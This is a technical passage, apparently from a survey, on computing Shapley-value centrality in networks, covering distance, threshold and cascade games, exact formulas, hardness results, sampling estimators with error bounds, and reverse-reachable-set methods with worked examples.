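With r = 2, A and B can each reach the whole example graph, so each of their units is split equally among six nodes. The groups of the other four nodes have four members each. C's group, for example, is A, B, C and D. A and B belong to all six groups and each score 2/6 + 4/4 = 1.333. C, D, a1 and a2 each score 2/6 + 2/4 = 0.833. A no longer leads B, as it did in the one-step game, because B is now close enough to activate a1 and a2 as well.

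The algorithm is as short as before, except that it has to find the groups:

```
for each node u:
    group = all nodes within distance r of u, including u
    for each node v in group:
        add 1 / (size of group) to the score of v
```

Finding the groups takes most of the time. Michalak and colleagues run Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, from every node, which takes O(nm + n² log n) time. On the power grid, the whole computation took about 13 seconds, with more than 12.5 of them spent finding shortest paths. Dharmawan and colleagues note that the search from each node can stop at the cut-off, which saves work when r is small.

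The argument still holds if nodes have different cut-offs. A cautious person whom only close friends can persuade might have a cut-off of 1, and a more impressionable person a cut-off of 3. Whether a node u can be reached depends on u's own cut-off and its distance from the nodes that might influence it. In a directed graph, that distance is measured along paths leading to u.

The fading game is a weighted sum of distance games, so the credit for u splits into parts, one for each distance. In the example graph, all nodes within three steps of u share f(3) equally, those within two steps also share f(2) − f(3) equally, and so on for shorter distances.

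In this example, a1 is the node to be reached and f(d) = 1/(1 + d). All six nodes are within three steps of a1, so they share the outermost layer of 1/4 and get 1/24 each. Four nodes are within two steps and share a layer of 1/12, which adds 1/48 each. A and a1 share the next layer of 1/6, which adds 1/12 each, and a1 alone gets the last layer of 1/2. In total, C and D get 1/24 each, a2 and B get 1/16 each, A gets 7/48 and a1 gets 31/48. These shares sum to 1.

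Working from the outside in, an algorithm needs only a running total for each u:

```
for each node u:
    share = 0, previous = 0
    for each distance d at which some node lies from u, largest first:
        size = number of nodes within distance d of u, including u
        add (f(d) − previous) / size to share
        previous = f(d)
        for each node v at distance d from u:
            add share to the score of v
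```

The running time is again O(nm + n² log n), since finding and sorting the distances still takes the most time. The scores on the example graph are 1.111 for A, 1.056 for B, 0.972 for C and D, and 0.944 for a1 and a2. The nodes rank in the same order as in the one-step game, but their scores are much closer together because half of each node's unit goes to the node itself and another quarter is split equally among all six nodes.

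### When one neighbour is not enough

In the threshold game, u counts if it belongs to the coalition or at least k of its neighbours do. A similar argument works, although the criterion is no longer being first in the group. If u has d neighbours, it is equally likely to be in any of the d + 1 positions in the order in which u and its neighbours join.

Suppose first that d is at least k. If u is among the first k to join, fewer than k neighbours have come before it, and u gets the credit for itself. This happens with probability k/(1 + d). Otherwise the credit goes to the k-th neighbour to join, which has already brought u in. This happens with probability (d − k + 1)/(1 + d), and since each of the d neighbours is equally likely to be the k-th, each gets (d − k + 1)/(d(1 + d)) on average.

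If d is smaller than k, the neighbours can never bring u in, so u keeps its whole unit. A minimum and a maximum cover both cases:

φ(v) = min(1, k/(1 + deg(v))) + Σ max(0, (deg(u) − k + 1)/(deg(u)(1 + deg(u)))), summed over the neighbours u of v

With k = 1 every share becomes 1/(1 + deg(u)), as in the one-step game. The algorithm also keeps its form and its running time of O(n + m):

```
for each node u:
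    d = degree of u
    add min(1, k / (1 + d)) to the score of u
    for each neighbour v of u:
        add max(0, (d − k + 1) / (d (1 + d))) to the score of v
```

Each node can have its own threshold here too, because the unit for u depends only on u's own k. Setting k to deg(u) + 1 describes a person whom no number of friends can persuade.

For k = 2 on the example graph, A and B each keep 1/2 of their own unit and give 1/6 to each of their three neighbours. C and D each keep 2/3 and give 1/6 to each of their two neighbours. a1 and a2 each have only one neighbour, so they keep their whole unit.

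| Node | From its own unit | From its neighbours' units | Score, k = 2 | One-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | 1 | 1/6 | 1.167 | 0.75 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.167 |
| C, D | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.917 |
| A | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.667 | 1.5 |

The ranking has reversed, with A last and its two dependants, a1 and a2, first. In the one-step game, A earned 1 of its 1.5 points by bringing in a1 and a2. It can't do so when k = 2, because each of them would need a second neighbour in the coalition. They now count only if they are seeded, so each gets full credit for itself. Any two of A's three neighbours can bring A in, so half of the time another node gets the credit for A.

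Nodes a1 and a2 therefore score high because they are hard to reach, and their scores are a poor measure of their power to persuade. If we count only the part of each score that comes from other nodes, B ranks first with 1/2, C and D follow with 1/3 each, and A, a1 and a2 tie at 1/6. An analyst looking for persuasive people should examine this part separately.

Raising k further moves more of each node's unit back to the node itself. With k = 3, A and B score 0.833 each and the other four score 1.083 each. From k = 4 on, no node has enough neighbours for others to bring it in, so a coalition is worth only its own size and all six nodes score 1.

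### Checking the total

Efficiency gives a quick check on any such computation, because the scores must sum to n, or to n times f(0) in the fading game. In the example with k = 2, the scores sum to 2 × 1.167 + 3 × 1 + 0.667 = 6, which equals n.

The threshold algorithm printed in Dharmawan and colleagues fails the test because its first term is 1/(1 + deg(v)), which is correct only for k = 1. On the example graph with k = 2, it gives B 0.75, C, D, a1 and a2 0.667 each, and A 0.417. These scores total 3.83 instead of 6, and B ranks first instead of a1 and a2. Michalak and colleagues, Szczepański, and Centrality Zoo's online entry *shapley value* give the correct first term, min(1, k/(1 + deg(v))). It is unclear whether the code for Dharmawan and colleagues' experiments contains the same error, which could affect their threshold results.

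The scores can be wrong even when their total is correct. Dharmawan and colleagues' algorithm for the distance game does not exclude the starting node, whose distance from itself is 0, from the set of nodes within the cut-off. If a programmer follows it literally, every node counts itself twice, once as the centre and once as its own neighbour. With a cut-off of 1, A then scores 1.267 instead of 1.5. The total is still 6 because each group's size and its number of shares both increase by one.

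Checking the total also fails to detect a mix-up of the two degrees in the one-step formula. Just before their proof, Michalak and colleagues write the probability with the degree of v, the node that receives the credit, although their proposition correctly uses the degree of u. A program that used the degree of v would give v 1 + deg(v) shares of 1/(1 + deg(v)), so every node in every network would score 1 and the total would still be right.

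A program's output is therefore also worth comparing with a case worked out from the definition. The three-node path x–y–z is enough to catch both errors. Its correct one-step scores are 5/6, 4/3 and 5/6. Double counting gives 11/12, 7/6 and 11/12, and the wrong degree gives 1, 1 and 1.

The check on the total applies to the Shapley value in particular. Tarkowski and colleagues extended the fast algorithms to all semivalues, a family of measures that average a node's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. One of these is the Banzhaf index, which treats all coalitions of the other nodes as equally likely. Under this index, v gets credit for u in the one-step game whenever none of the other deg(u) members of u's group is in the coalition, which has probability 1/2 to the power deg(u). The example scores are 1.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.625 for each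 of the others. Their sum of 4.5 is not an error, because Banzhaf scores need not add up to the number of nodes.

### Approximating weighted thresholds

The threshold formula relies on u's neighbours being interchangeable, which they no longer are in the weighted threshold game, because it adds up edge weights instead of counting neighbours.

Suppose A has a threshold of 2, its edge from B has weight 2, and its edges from a1 and a2 have weight 1 each. B alone can bring A in, but a1 and a2 can only do it together. Averaging over all orders of these four nodes gives A and B 5/12 each of A's unit, and a1 and a2 1/12 each. B's share is five times as large as a1's, although its edge is only twice as heavy.

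No simple rule turns weights into shares, so calculating a neighbour's share exactly requires examining every set of neighbours that could join before it. If u has d neighbours, there are 2 to the power d − 1 such sets. This is manageable for nodes of low degree, since 15 neighbours give 16,384 sets per share, but infeasible for a node with 60 neighbours.

Michalak and colleagues therefore approximate v's share of u's unit by considering each possible number j of u's other neighbours that join before v. The probability that exactly j of them join before v, and that u joins after v, is (d − j)/(d(d + 1)). Then v brings u in if the combined weight of the j earlier neighbours is below the threshold but reaches it once the weight of v's edge to u is added.

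The j earlier neighbours are a random selection from the other d − 1. The mean and variance of their total weight are easy to calculate from the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares. The exact distribution is harder to calculate, so Michalak and colleagues replace it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. They use it to estimate the probability that the total falls in the required range, multiply this by the probability for j, and sum over all j. For u's own share, they take the probability that j randomly chosen neighbours fall short of the threshold and average it over j from 0 to d.

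The running time is O(nm). A bell curve describes a sum of many weights better than a sum of two or three, so the approximation is more accurate for nodes with many neighbours. On complete graphs (where every pair of nodes shares an edge) with random weights, the error was about 10% with 6 nodes and about 5% with 12. For nodes with few neighbours, Michalak and colleagues suggest going through all the sets instead. They had no exact scores for graphs with 1,000 nodes, but the approximation agreed with estimates from sampling to within about 5%.

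### Where exact formulas stop

There is reason to expect that no fast exact formula exists for weighted thresholds. Whether u becomes active is in effect decided by a weighted vote. The voters are u's neighbours and u itself. Each neighbour has as many votes as the weight of its edge to u, u has enough votes to win alone, and the threshold is the quota.

Computing the Shapley value in weighted voting games is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, such as counting the sets of voters that reach the quota. #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class. An algorithm that solved one of them in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a power of the input's size, could be used to solve every problem in #P in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm. Michalak and colleagues write that the weighted threshold game seems at least as hard as weighted voting,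 but they do not prove it.

Weights alone do not make the exact score hard to compute. Ryzák and Kroupa (2026), in *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks*, study a game in which a coalition is worth the weights of all edges between its members, plus, for each member, the smallest weight on any edge that reaches it from outside. An exact formula gives the score in polynomial time. The weight of an internal edge splits equally between its two ends. The smallest outside weight changes only when the neighbour at the other end of that edge joins the coalition, so a member's neighbours matter one after another, from the lightest edge to the heaviest. The game then breaks down into a short chain of coalitions, each with a dividend that its members share equally. A game that adds up weights and compares the sum with a threshold does not break down in this way.

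Connectivity games, in which every disconnected coalition is worth 0, are hard for another reason. Removing a single node can reduce a coalition's worth to 0, so that worth is not a sum of small contributions that each depend on a few nodes.

Szczepański proves that computing the Shapley value here is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P. He shows that a fast method could also be used to count the connected coalitions in any graph, which is #P-complete. In the version where each connected coalition is worth 1, suppose the graph gains a node z with no edges. Adding z to a connected coalition disconnects it and lowers its worth from 1 to 0, while a disconnected coalition stays at 0. Apart from a few small coalitions that are easy to treat separately, z's score is therefore minus the probability that the nodes before it in a random order form a connected coalition.

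This probability combines the unknown numbers of connected coalitions of each size, so the score gives one equation for them. Adding more nodes without edges changes the weights in the equation but not the unknowns, so adding enough nodes gives as many equations as unknowns. Szczepański shows that this system has exactly one solution. Anyone who could compute the scores quickly could therefore solve the system and find the number of connected coalitions of each size.

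For small networks, he gives an exact algorithm that goes through only the connected coalitions. This helps when few coalitions are connected, as in many terrorist networks, where most pairs of people have no direct tie. But a network with few edges can still have many connected coalitions. A star with one hub and 49 outer nodes has only 49 edges, yet the hub forms a connected coalition with any selection of the outer nodes, which makes more than 500 trillion coalitions to examine.

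## Estimating scores by sampling random orders

Nobody knows a fast exact formula for cascades in general, for weighted thresholds or for connectivity games. But each score is an average over orders, so a random sample of orders can estimate it. Mann and Shapley sampled orders in 1960 to measure voting power in the US electoral college. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, made this a general method for cooperative games.

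### Adding nodes one at a time

The method draws a random order of all the nodes, adds them to an empty coalition one by one and records each node's marginal contribution. After t orders, a node's estimated score is the average of its t contributions.

In the one-step game on the six-node graph, one possible order is C, a1, B, A, D, a2. C adds 3 (itself, B and D) and a1 adds 2 (itself and A). B adds nothing, because the coalition already reaches B and all its neighbours. A adds 1 by reaching a2, and D and a2 add nothing.

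A node's Shapley score is its expected contribution in a random order, so the estimate is right on average. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of sampled orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

A program can update the coalition's worth as each node joins, rather than recompute it from scratch. For the one-step game, Michalak and colleagues keep a list of the nodes reached so far and check only each newcomer and its neighbours. For the threshold game, they also count how many of each node's neighbours are in the coalition, and the newcomer that raises a count to k gets the credit. One order takes O(n + m) time in both games. The fading game is slower, at about n² comparisons per order, because the program has to compare every node's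 stored distance from the coalition with its distance from the newcomer.

### One pass through a cascade

In the cascade game, the worth σ is itself an average over random runs. *Determining Top-k Nodes in Social Networks using Shapley Value* (Narayanam, 2009) gives the sampling loop for this worth under the linear threshold model. If a program estimates each σ from 1,000 simulated runs, a single order of 1,000 nodes takes a million runs.

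A node's score is also the average of its scores in the separate live-edge graphs, so a program can draw the graph and the order together. Each round then needs only one live-edge graph:

```
for each of t rounds:
    draw a live-edge graph and a random order
    mark every node as unreached
    for each node v in the order:
        if v is unreached:
            search from v along live edges, entering only unreached nodes
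            mark the nodes found, including v, as reached
            add their number to the total of v
score of v = total of v / t
```

The search can stop at any node already reached, because everything reachable from that node has been reached too. No node is searched twice, so a whole round takes O(n + m) time. The program can wait to toss the coin for each directed edge until the search gets to it.

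In this example, the graph's edges follow the degree rule, under which an edge into a node with m neighbours has probability 1/m. In one draw, the live edges are A→a1, A→a2, B→A, B→C and D→B. Suppose the order is C, A, D, a1, B, a2. C has no outgoing live edges, so it adds only itself. A adds 3 (itself, a1 and a2). D adds 2 (itself and B), and the search stops at B because its live edges lead only to A and C, which are already counted. The other three nodes add nothing because they have already been reached.

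The contributions in every round add up to 6, the number of nodes. In a network of n nodes, the estimated scores therefore always sum to n, however few orders are sampled. Checking this total is a good way to catch programming errors, but it doesn't measure sampling error.

The linear threshold model allows a similar shortcut. The program draws all the thresholds at the start of a round, then adds the nodes one by one and lets the spreading finish after each addition. Active nodes stay active, and an extra active neighbour never prevents a node from activating, so the outcome is the same as if all the seeds had started together. The shortcut also works for thresholds that are fixed in advance.

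Sampling is unnecessary when each edge has the same probability in both directions, because every node then scores exactly 1, whatever the probabilities are. One coin flip per edge can decide both directions, so the live-edge graph splits into connected pieces. In a random order, the first node to join from a piece of s nodes adds s, and the others in that piece add nothing. Each node in the piece is first with probability 1/s, so its expected contribution is 1. Any ranking an analyst gets by sampling such a game is therefore entirely noise.

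### How many orders are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. It requires only the range r, the difference between the largest and smallest possible contribution. For one node and t orders, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2tε²/r²)

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, use this to find the sample size for a single player. To cover all n nodes at once, we can add up their n error probabilities. This is valid even though the nodes share the same orders, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Requiring the sum to be at most δ gives

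t ≥ r² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

For 1,000 nodes, a range of 50, an error of at most 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 53,000 orders. A single node would need about 18,400, so covering all 1,000 less than triples the number of orders. The range has a much larger effect. A range of 50 suits a one-step game in which no node has more than 49 neighbours, but in a cascade one node may reach the whole network, and a range of 1,000 raises the requirement to about 21 million orders.

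The bound is very conservative. In the one-step game on the example graph, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.167, so A stays ahead if both errors are below 1/6. With r = 4 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,580 orders, although only 720 exist and using each once would give the exact scores. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even if every contribution lies at one end of the range or the other. In that case the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, could be as high as r²/4 = 4, whereas A's contributions have a variance of 2.05.

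If the variance σ² of a player's contributions is known, Chebyshev's inequality can be used instead, and Maleki and colleagues derive from it a sample size of σ²/(δε²) for one player. This can be much smaller than the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality when large contributions are rare. For example, in a connected undirected network of 1,000 nodes where transmission is certain, the first node to join adds 1,000 and the rest add nothing, so the variance is 999. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, estimating one node's score requires about 80,000 orders under Chebyshev's inequality and 7.4 million under Hoeffding's. When only the range is known, Hoeffding's inequality is the better choice for any δ up to 0.23, according to *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games* (Saavedra-Nieves, 2022). The paper also uses sampling with connectivity games to rank the 47 members of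 the network behind the attacks in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016.

### Reducing the variance

Much of the variation in a node's contributions comes from its place in the order. A adds 4 when it joins the example coalition first. On average, it adds 2.4 when it joins second, 1.4 third, 0.8 fourth, 0.4 fifth and 0 last. These differences account for 1.84 of the total variance of 2.05.

Stratified sampling removes this part of the variance. It takes a fixed number of samples for each coalition size, averages them within each size, and then averages the results, so A's position is no longer left to chance. With the samples spread evenly over the six sizes, the variance of A's estimate is about a tenth of that from plain sampling with the same number of samples.

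Maleki and colleagues take more samples from larger coalitions, in proportion to (k + 1)^(2/3) for coalitions of size k. They derived this rule for games in which the possible range of a contribution grows with coalition size. In the one-step game, contributions tend to shrink as the coalition grows, and A's contribution varies most when two nodes have joined before it, so it is better to base the sample sizes on measured variances. Castro, Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, chose the sample sizes to minimise the variance and reported gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case.

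On a large network, stratification needs many samples because it treats each node separately. Mitchell and colleagues put the minimum at 2n² samples for n players and had to leave the method out of their tests on data with 90 and 107 features. The power grid with 4,940 nodes would need at least about 49 million samples, and its nodes could not share orders as they do in plain sampling.

Antithetic sampling keeps the shared orders but follows each random order with its reverse. A node that joins early in one order joins late in the other, so a high contribution tends to be paired with a low one. For A, the correlation between the two contributions is −0.84. Their average has a variance of 1/6, about a sixth of the variance with two independent orders.

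On the three-node path x–y–z, y's true score is 4/3. Its contribution in a single order is 0, 1 or 3, but the average over an order and its reverse is either 1 or 1.5. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that one order and its reverse give every score exactly if the worth contains no interactions among more than two players. The path fails this condition because the set of all three nodes has a nonzero Harsanyi dividend (+1). In the one-step game, any node with two or more neighbours creates such an interaction, so pairing each order with its reverse reduces the error on real networks but does not eliminate it.

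Mitchell and colleagues compared antithetic sampling with four earlier approaches on decision-tree models for six data sets, and it had the lowest error on all six. They then extended it from two related orders to 2(n − 1) orders that differ from one another as much as possible, which did even better on all six as the number of samples grew. However, *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) reports that using reversed orders often made estimates converge more than twice as fast on well-conditioned data but helped little on poorly conditioned data.

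These tests involved machine-learning models, where evaluating a coalition is slow enough to justify spending time on choosing good orders. One of Mitchell and colleagues' methods, kernel herding, took up to 242 seconds to choose 1,000 orders of 200 players. In a network game, a pass through an order may take only milliseconds, so drawing more orders would be a better use of that time. Reversing an order takes almost no time, so it is the easiest improvement to adopt. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) samples the worths of coalitions directly, which likewise suits games where each worth is slow to compute, but a network program gets a whole series of contributions from a single pass.

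### Stopping when the ranking is settled

An analyst who needs only a ranking can often stop long before every score is accurate. What matters is whether the gap between two scores is large compared with the error in their estimated difference. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, write the variance of the difference between two players' contributions as

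σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2 Cov(i, j)

The covariance, Cov(i, j), is positive if the two contributions tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For large t, the estimated difference roughly follows a normal distribution, and the probability of ranking the pair correctly depends on √t times the gap between their true scores, divided by the standard deviation of the difference between their contributions in a single random order.

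In the one-step game, using the same orders for A and B makes the estimated difference between their scores slightly more variable than using separate orders would, because the covariance between their contributions is −0.36. Covariances between nodes are negative on average because the contributions in each order always sum to n, so a larger contribution from one node leaves a smaller total for the others. Sharing orders still saves work because one set can be used to estimate every node's score.

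Kolpaczki and colleagues get a positive covariance by comparing players on the same coalition. They draw a coalition size from 0 to n, then a random coalition of that size. For each player, they subtract the coalition's worth without that player from its worth with that player. A and B both add little to a large coalition and a lot to an empty one, so the covariance of their contributions rises to +1.67.

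The table shows how this affects the comparison of A and B, whose scores differ by 1/3. The last column uses the normal approximation.

| Sampling scheme | Variance of the difference, per draw | Draws for a 97.5% chance of ranking A above B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate orders for A and B | 4.52 | 157 for each node |
| Shared orders | 5.23 | 181 |
| Shared orders with their reverses | 1.78 | 62 (31 pairs) |
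| Shared coalitions | 1.18 | 41 |

In the one-step game, the program needs only one pass through the network for each shared coalition, counting how many members of each node's group are in the coalition. If there are none, any member of the group would add that node by joining. If there is exactly one, that member is credited with the node. In a cascade, the searches from different newcomers overlap and the program cannot combine them in this way, so reversed orders may be better.

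In practice the gap and the variance are unknown, so the program has to estimate them as it runs. For every order, it can record the difference between two nodes adjacent in the ranking. It can then compute a 95% confidence interval, which is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √t. If the interval excludes 0, the data support the ranking of the two nodes. When each order is paired with its reverse, the pair has to count as a single observation because its two halves are not independent. Mayer and Wüthrich show that the normal approximation also holds for such pairs as their number grows.

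If only the top k nodes matter, most of these comparisons are unnecessary. Kolpaczki and colleagues describe SHAP@K, a method by Kariyappa and colleagues (2024) that finds the node inside the current top k and the node outside it whose confidence intervals overlap most. It takes more samples for those two nodes and stops when no overlap exceeds a chosen tolerance. On a network, focusing on two nodes saves little computation if a single pass gives contributions for every node, but the stopping rule is still useful.

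The tolerance is needed because scores can tie. C and D have exactly the same score, so sampling more orders cannot separate them, and a rule that waits for a clear gap would never stop. Kolpaczki and colleagues accept any set of k players whose scores have the highest possible total. In the example, either A, B and C or A, B and D would be a correct top three.

Such rules can also stop too early, because checking the intervals after every batch makes a gap more likely to appear by chance. The intervals therefore need to be wider than for a single check. Maleki and colleagues object that the intervals Castro, Gómez and Tejada used rely on a normal approximation, which is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Its error in a finite sample is unknown without some knowledge of how the contributions are distributed.

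In the connected network of 1,000 nodes, for example, at most 500 nodes have joined first after 500 orders, so at least half have an estimated score of 0 and an estimated variance of 0. Their confidence intervals have zero width and exclude their true score of 1.

### Sampling against exact formulas

Where an exact formula exists, it is usually far faster than sampling. Michalak and colleagues also sampled the one-step game on the power grid. Sampling took more than 200 milliseconds on average to bring the error down to 20%, and more than 2,000 to bring it down to 5%. The exact scores took 0.43 milliseconds, so reaching 5% error took over 4,600 times as long. They measured the error as the largest discrepancy between any node's estimated and exact scores, so one badly estimated node was enough to make the error large.

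Under the 1/√t rule, the time needed rises as the inverse square of the error, which is slower than the exponential growth they describe. Reducing the error from 5% to 1% would still take about 25 times as long.

The exact method's advantage is smaller in the distance game, because both methods first have to find the shortest paths. It is largest in the fading game, where sampling took more than 40 hours to approach an error of 50% on a collaboration network of 16,705 astrophysicists. A single order on that network requires about 279 million distance comparisons. Michalak and colleagues ran this experiment only once because it took so long, and the error sometimes rose slightly as they added orders.

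Sampling compares better with the approximation for weighted thresholds, which is also inexact. On complete graphs with six nodes and high thresholds, sampling reached a lower average error than the approximation in 0.38 milliseconds. On graphs with 1,000 nodes, the approximation was at least twice as fast as sampling.

Suri and Narahari sampled between 3,000 and 10,000 random orders to choose 15 researchers from a network of 8,361 physicists. They called the results "convincingly accurate" even for moderate sample sizes. Their published formula divides by t! instead of t, where t is the number of sampled orders. This error makes the scores far too small but doesn't change the ranking.

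They left it to later work to determine how many orders are enough. If no author had more than 49 co-authors, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee with 95% confidence that 10,000 orders give errors below about 1.26, but the average score is only 1. The actual errors were probably much smaller, but their experiment did not measure them. It counted the co-authors of the 15 chosen researchers, and that number can stay almost the same while individual scores and ranks are still changing.

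## Estimating cascade scores by tracing influence backwards

Sampling random orders in the cascade game has two sources of noise, the live-edge graph and the order in which the nodes join. Chen and Teng removed the second by picking one node, finding every node that could have activated it, and splitting the credit for activating it equally among those nodes. This single division replaces the average over all orders. When cascades are small, each search also covers only a small part of the network.

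### Reverse reachable sets

The nodes that could have activated the chosen node, together with the node itself, form its reverse reachable set. Borgs, Brautbar, Chayes and Lucier introduced these sets in 2014 to speed up the choice of seeds. A program builds one by following edges against their direction:

```
pick a root at random from all n nodes
R = {root}
for each node x in R, including nodes added along the way:
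    for each edge from a node y outside R to x:
        toss the coin for this edge
        if the edge is live, add y to R
```

R has the same distribution as the set of nodes that can reach the root in a complete live-edge graph. The program can ignore edges that do not lead into R, because they do not affect whether the root becomes active.

The previous section followed one random order through a live-edge graph of the six-node example, in which the live edges were A→a1, A→a2, B→A, B→C and D→B. Tracing back from the root a1 leads to A, then B, then D, where it ends because no live edge leads into D. Any of the four nodes a1, A, B and D would activate a1 if it were the seed, so each gets 1/4 of the credit for a1. The table shows the same calculation for every root.

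| Root | Reverse reachable set | Share for each member |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, D | 1/3 |
| B | B, D | 1/2 |
| C | B, C, D | 1/3 |
| D | D | 1 |
| a1 | a1, A, B, D | 1/4 |
| a2 | a2, A, B, D | 1/4 |

D belongs to all six sets and receives a total of 2.667. B receives 1.667, A 0.833, C 0.333, and a1 and a2 0.25 each. These are the exact Shapley scores for this live-edge graph, equal to the average over all 720 orders.

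The live edges came from the degree rule, which makes the edges into a1 and a2 always live. The other ten directed edges may or may not be live, so there are 1,024 possible graphs. Averaging over these graphs, weighted by their probabilities, gives cascade scores of 1.535 for A, 1.233 for B, 0.956 each for C and D, and 0.660 each for a1 and a2. A large network has too many possible graphs to list, so the program samples roots and coin tosses instead.

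### Proof of the identity

The method depends on an identity for the Shapley score of any node i:

φ(i) = n × E[X(i)], where X(i) = 1/|R| if i is in R, and 0 otherwise

The proof starts with the worth of a coalition S. If S is the seed set, the root becomes active exactly when S contains a member of R. The root is equally likely to be any node, so the probability that it becomes active is σ(S)/n, the expected fraction of the network that S activates. Therefore

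σ(S) = n × Pr(S contains a member of R)

Adding i to S makes a difference only if i is in R and no member of S is. The marginal contribution of i is therefore

σ(S ∪ {i}) − σ(S) = n × Pr(i is in R and S contains no member of R)

For the Shapley score, S is the set of nodes that come before i in a random order. The order is independent of R, so we can fix R and average over the orders first. If i is in R, the probability that S contains no member of R is 1/|R|, because each member of R is equally likely to be the first of them to join. If i is not in R, it contributes nothing. Averaging over R gives the identity. This is the equal-split argument from the one-step game, with a random set in place of a fixed group.

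For a single seed, the formula for σ(S) becomes σ({i}) = n × Pr(i is in R). A program that adds 1 to the score of each member of R, instead of 1/|R|, therefore estimates individual influence. The same collection of sets is enough to estimate both measures. Individual influence depends only on how often a node appears in the sets, while the Shapley score also depends on how many other nodes appear with it.

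### A three-node cascade by hand

Chen and Teng illustrate the difference with three nodes. Nodes v and w each activate u with probability p, u activates each of them with probability 1/2, and no edge joins v to w. The table lists the possible sets for p = 0.6 and their probabilities given the root. The sets for root w are those for root v with v and w swapped.

| Root | Set | Probability | Share for each member |
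|---|---|---|---|
| u | u | 0.16 | 1 |
| u | u, v | 0.24 | 1/2 |
| u | u, w | 0.24 | 1/2 |
| u | u, v, w | 0.36 | 1/3 |
| v | v | 0.5 | 1 |
| v | u, v | 0.2 | 1/2 |
| v | u, v, w | 0.3 | 1/3 |

Each root has probability 1/3, which cancels the factor n = 3, so a node's score is the sum of its expected shares for the three roots. When u is the root, u's expected share is 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.52. Its expected share is 0.2 for each of the other two roots, so its score is 0.92. Node v's expected share is 0.7 when v is the root, 0.24 when u is and 0.1 when w is, so its score is 1.04. Node w also scores 1.04, and the three scores sum to 3.

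Individual influence ranks the nodes in the opposite order. It is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 for u and 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.9 for v and w. Node u reaches slightly more nodes on average, but it is also easier to activate. With probability 0.84, another node could activate u, and u then shares the credit for its own activation. For v and w, this probability is only 0.5.

For other values of p, the score of u is 3/2 − 7p/6 + p²/3. At p = 1/2, every edge has the same probability in both directions, so all three nodes score 1. When p is greater than 1/2, the score of u falls below 1, and so below the scores of v and w. The individual influence of v is 1 + 3p/2, which exceeds u's influence of 2 only when p is greater than 2/3. The rankings by score and by individual influence therefore disagree when p is between 1/2 and 2/3.

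### The two phases of ASV-RR

The average share that a node gets from one set is its score divided by n, which is tiny on a large network. The number of sets needed for a given relative error is therefore proportional to n divided by the score, but the score is not known in advance. Chen and Teng solve this with a two-phase algorithm, "Approximate Shapley Value by RR Set" (ASV-RR). The user chooses the relative error ε, a parameter ℓ that controls how likely the algorithm is to exceed that error, and the number k of top nodes whose scores matter most.

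The first phase looks for a lower bound on the k-th largest score. It starts with a guess of x = n/2 and halves the guess in each round. The number of sets required is proportional to 1/x, so the total roughly doubles each time. After each round, the algorithm checks whether the k-th largest estimate is at least (1 + √2ε)x. If it is, the algorithm sets the lower bound L to that estimate divided by 1 + √2ε. If no guess passes within about log₂ n rounds, it sets L to 1.

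The second phase resets every total to zero and draws t new sets, where

t = n × ((ℓ + 1) ln n + ln 4) × (2 + 2ε/3) / (ε² L), rounded up

Each set adds 1/|R| to the total of each of its members, and a node's estimated score is n/t times its total. The algorithm does not reuse the sets from the first phase, because their number depended on their contents and including them would bias the estimates. It can discard each set after adding the shares, whereas IMM (Tang, Shi and Xiao, 2015), the seed-selection algorithm on which ASV-RR is modelled, has to keep its sets in memory.

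The estimates are unbiased, and they sum to n in every run because each set distributes one unit of credit. With probability at least 1 − 1/n^ℓ, the error for each node is at most ε times the node's own score or the k-th largest score, whichever is larger.

The error guarantee requires the k-th largest score to be at least 1. Because the average score is 1, k = 1 always meets this condition, but a larger k may not. In the six-node graph under the degree rule, only A and B score above 1, so k can be at most 2. The guarantee is also weak for nodes far down the ranking. If the k-th largest score is 5 and ε is 0.5, the estimate for a node with a true score of 1 could be off by 2.5.

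### How long it takes

The running time is the number of sets multiplied by the time to build one. To build R, the program examines every edge that leads into a member of R. A randomly chosen edge leads into a given node with probability proportional to that node's number of incoming edges. Let s be the expected individual influence of a node picked with these probabilities. Any node belongs to R with probability equal to its individual influence divided by n, so a randomly chosen edge leads into R with probability s/n. The program therefore examines an average of ms/n edges per set, where m is the total number of directed edges. In the six-node graph under the degree rule, this is about 5.8 of the 12 directed edges.

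Multiplying by the number of sets gives an expected running time of

O(ℓ (m + n) log n × s / (φₖ ε²))

where φₖ is the k-th largest Shapley score. The bound assumes that the program can draw the live edges into a node in time proportional to their number, and it holds whenever ℓ is at least 1. If s and φₖ are of similar size, the running time is nearly proportional to the size of the network. In most of the data sets that Chen and Teng tested, s was smaller than φₖ.

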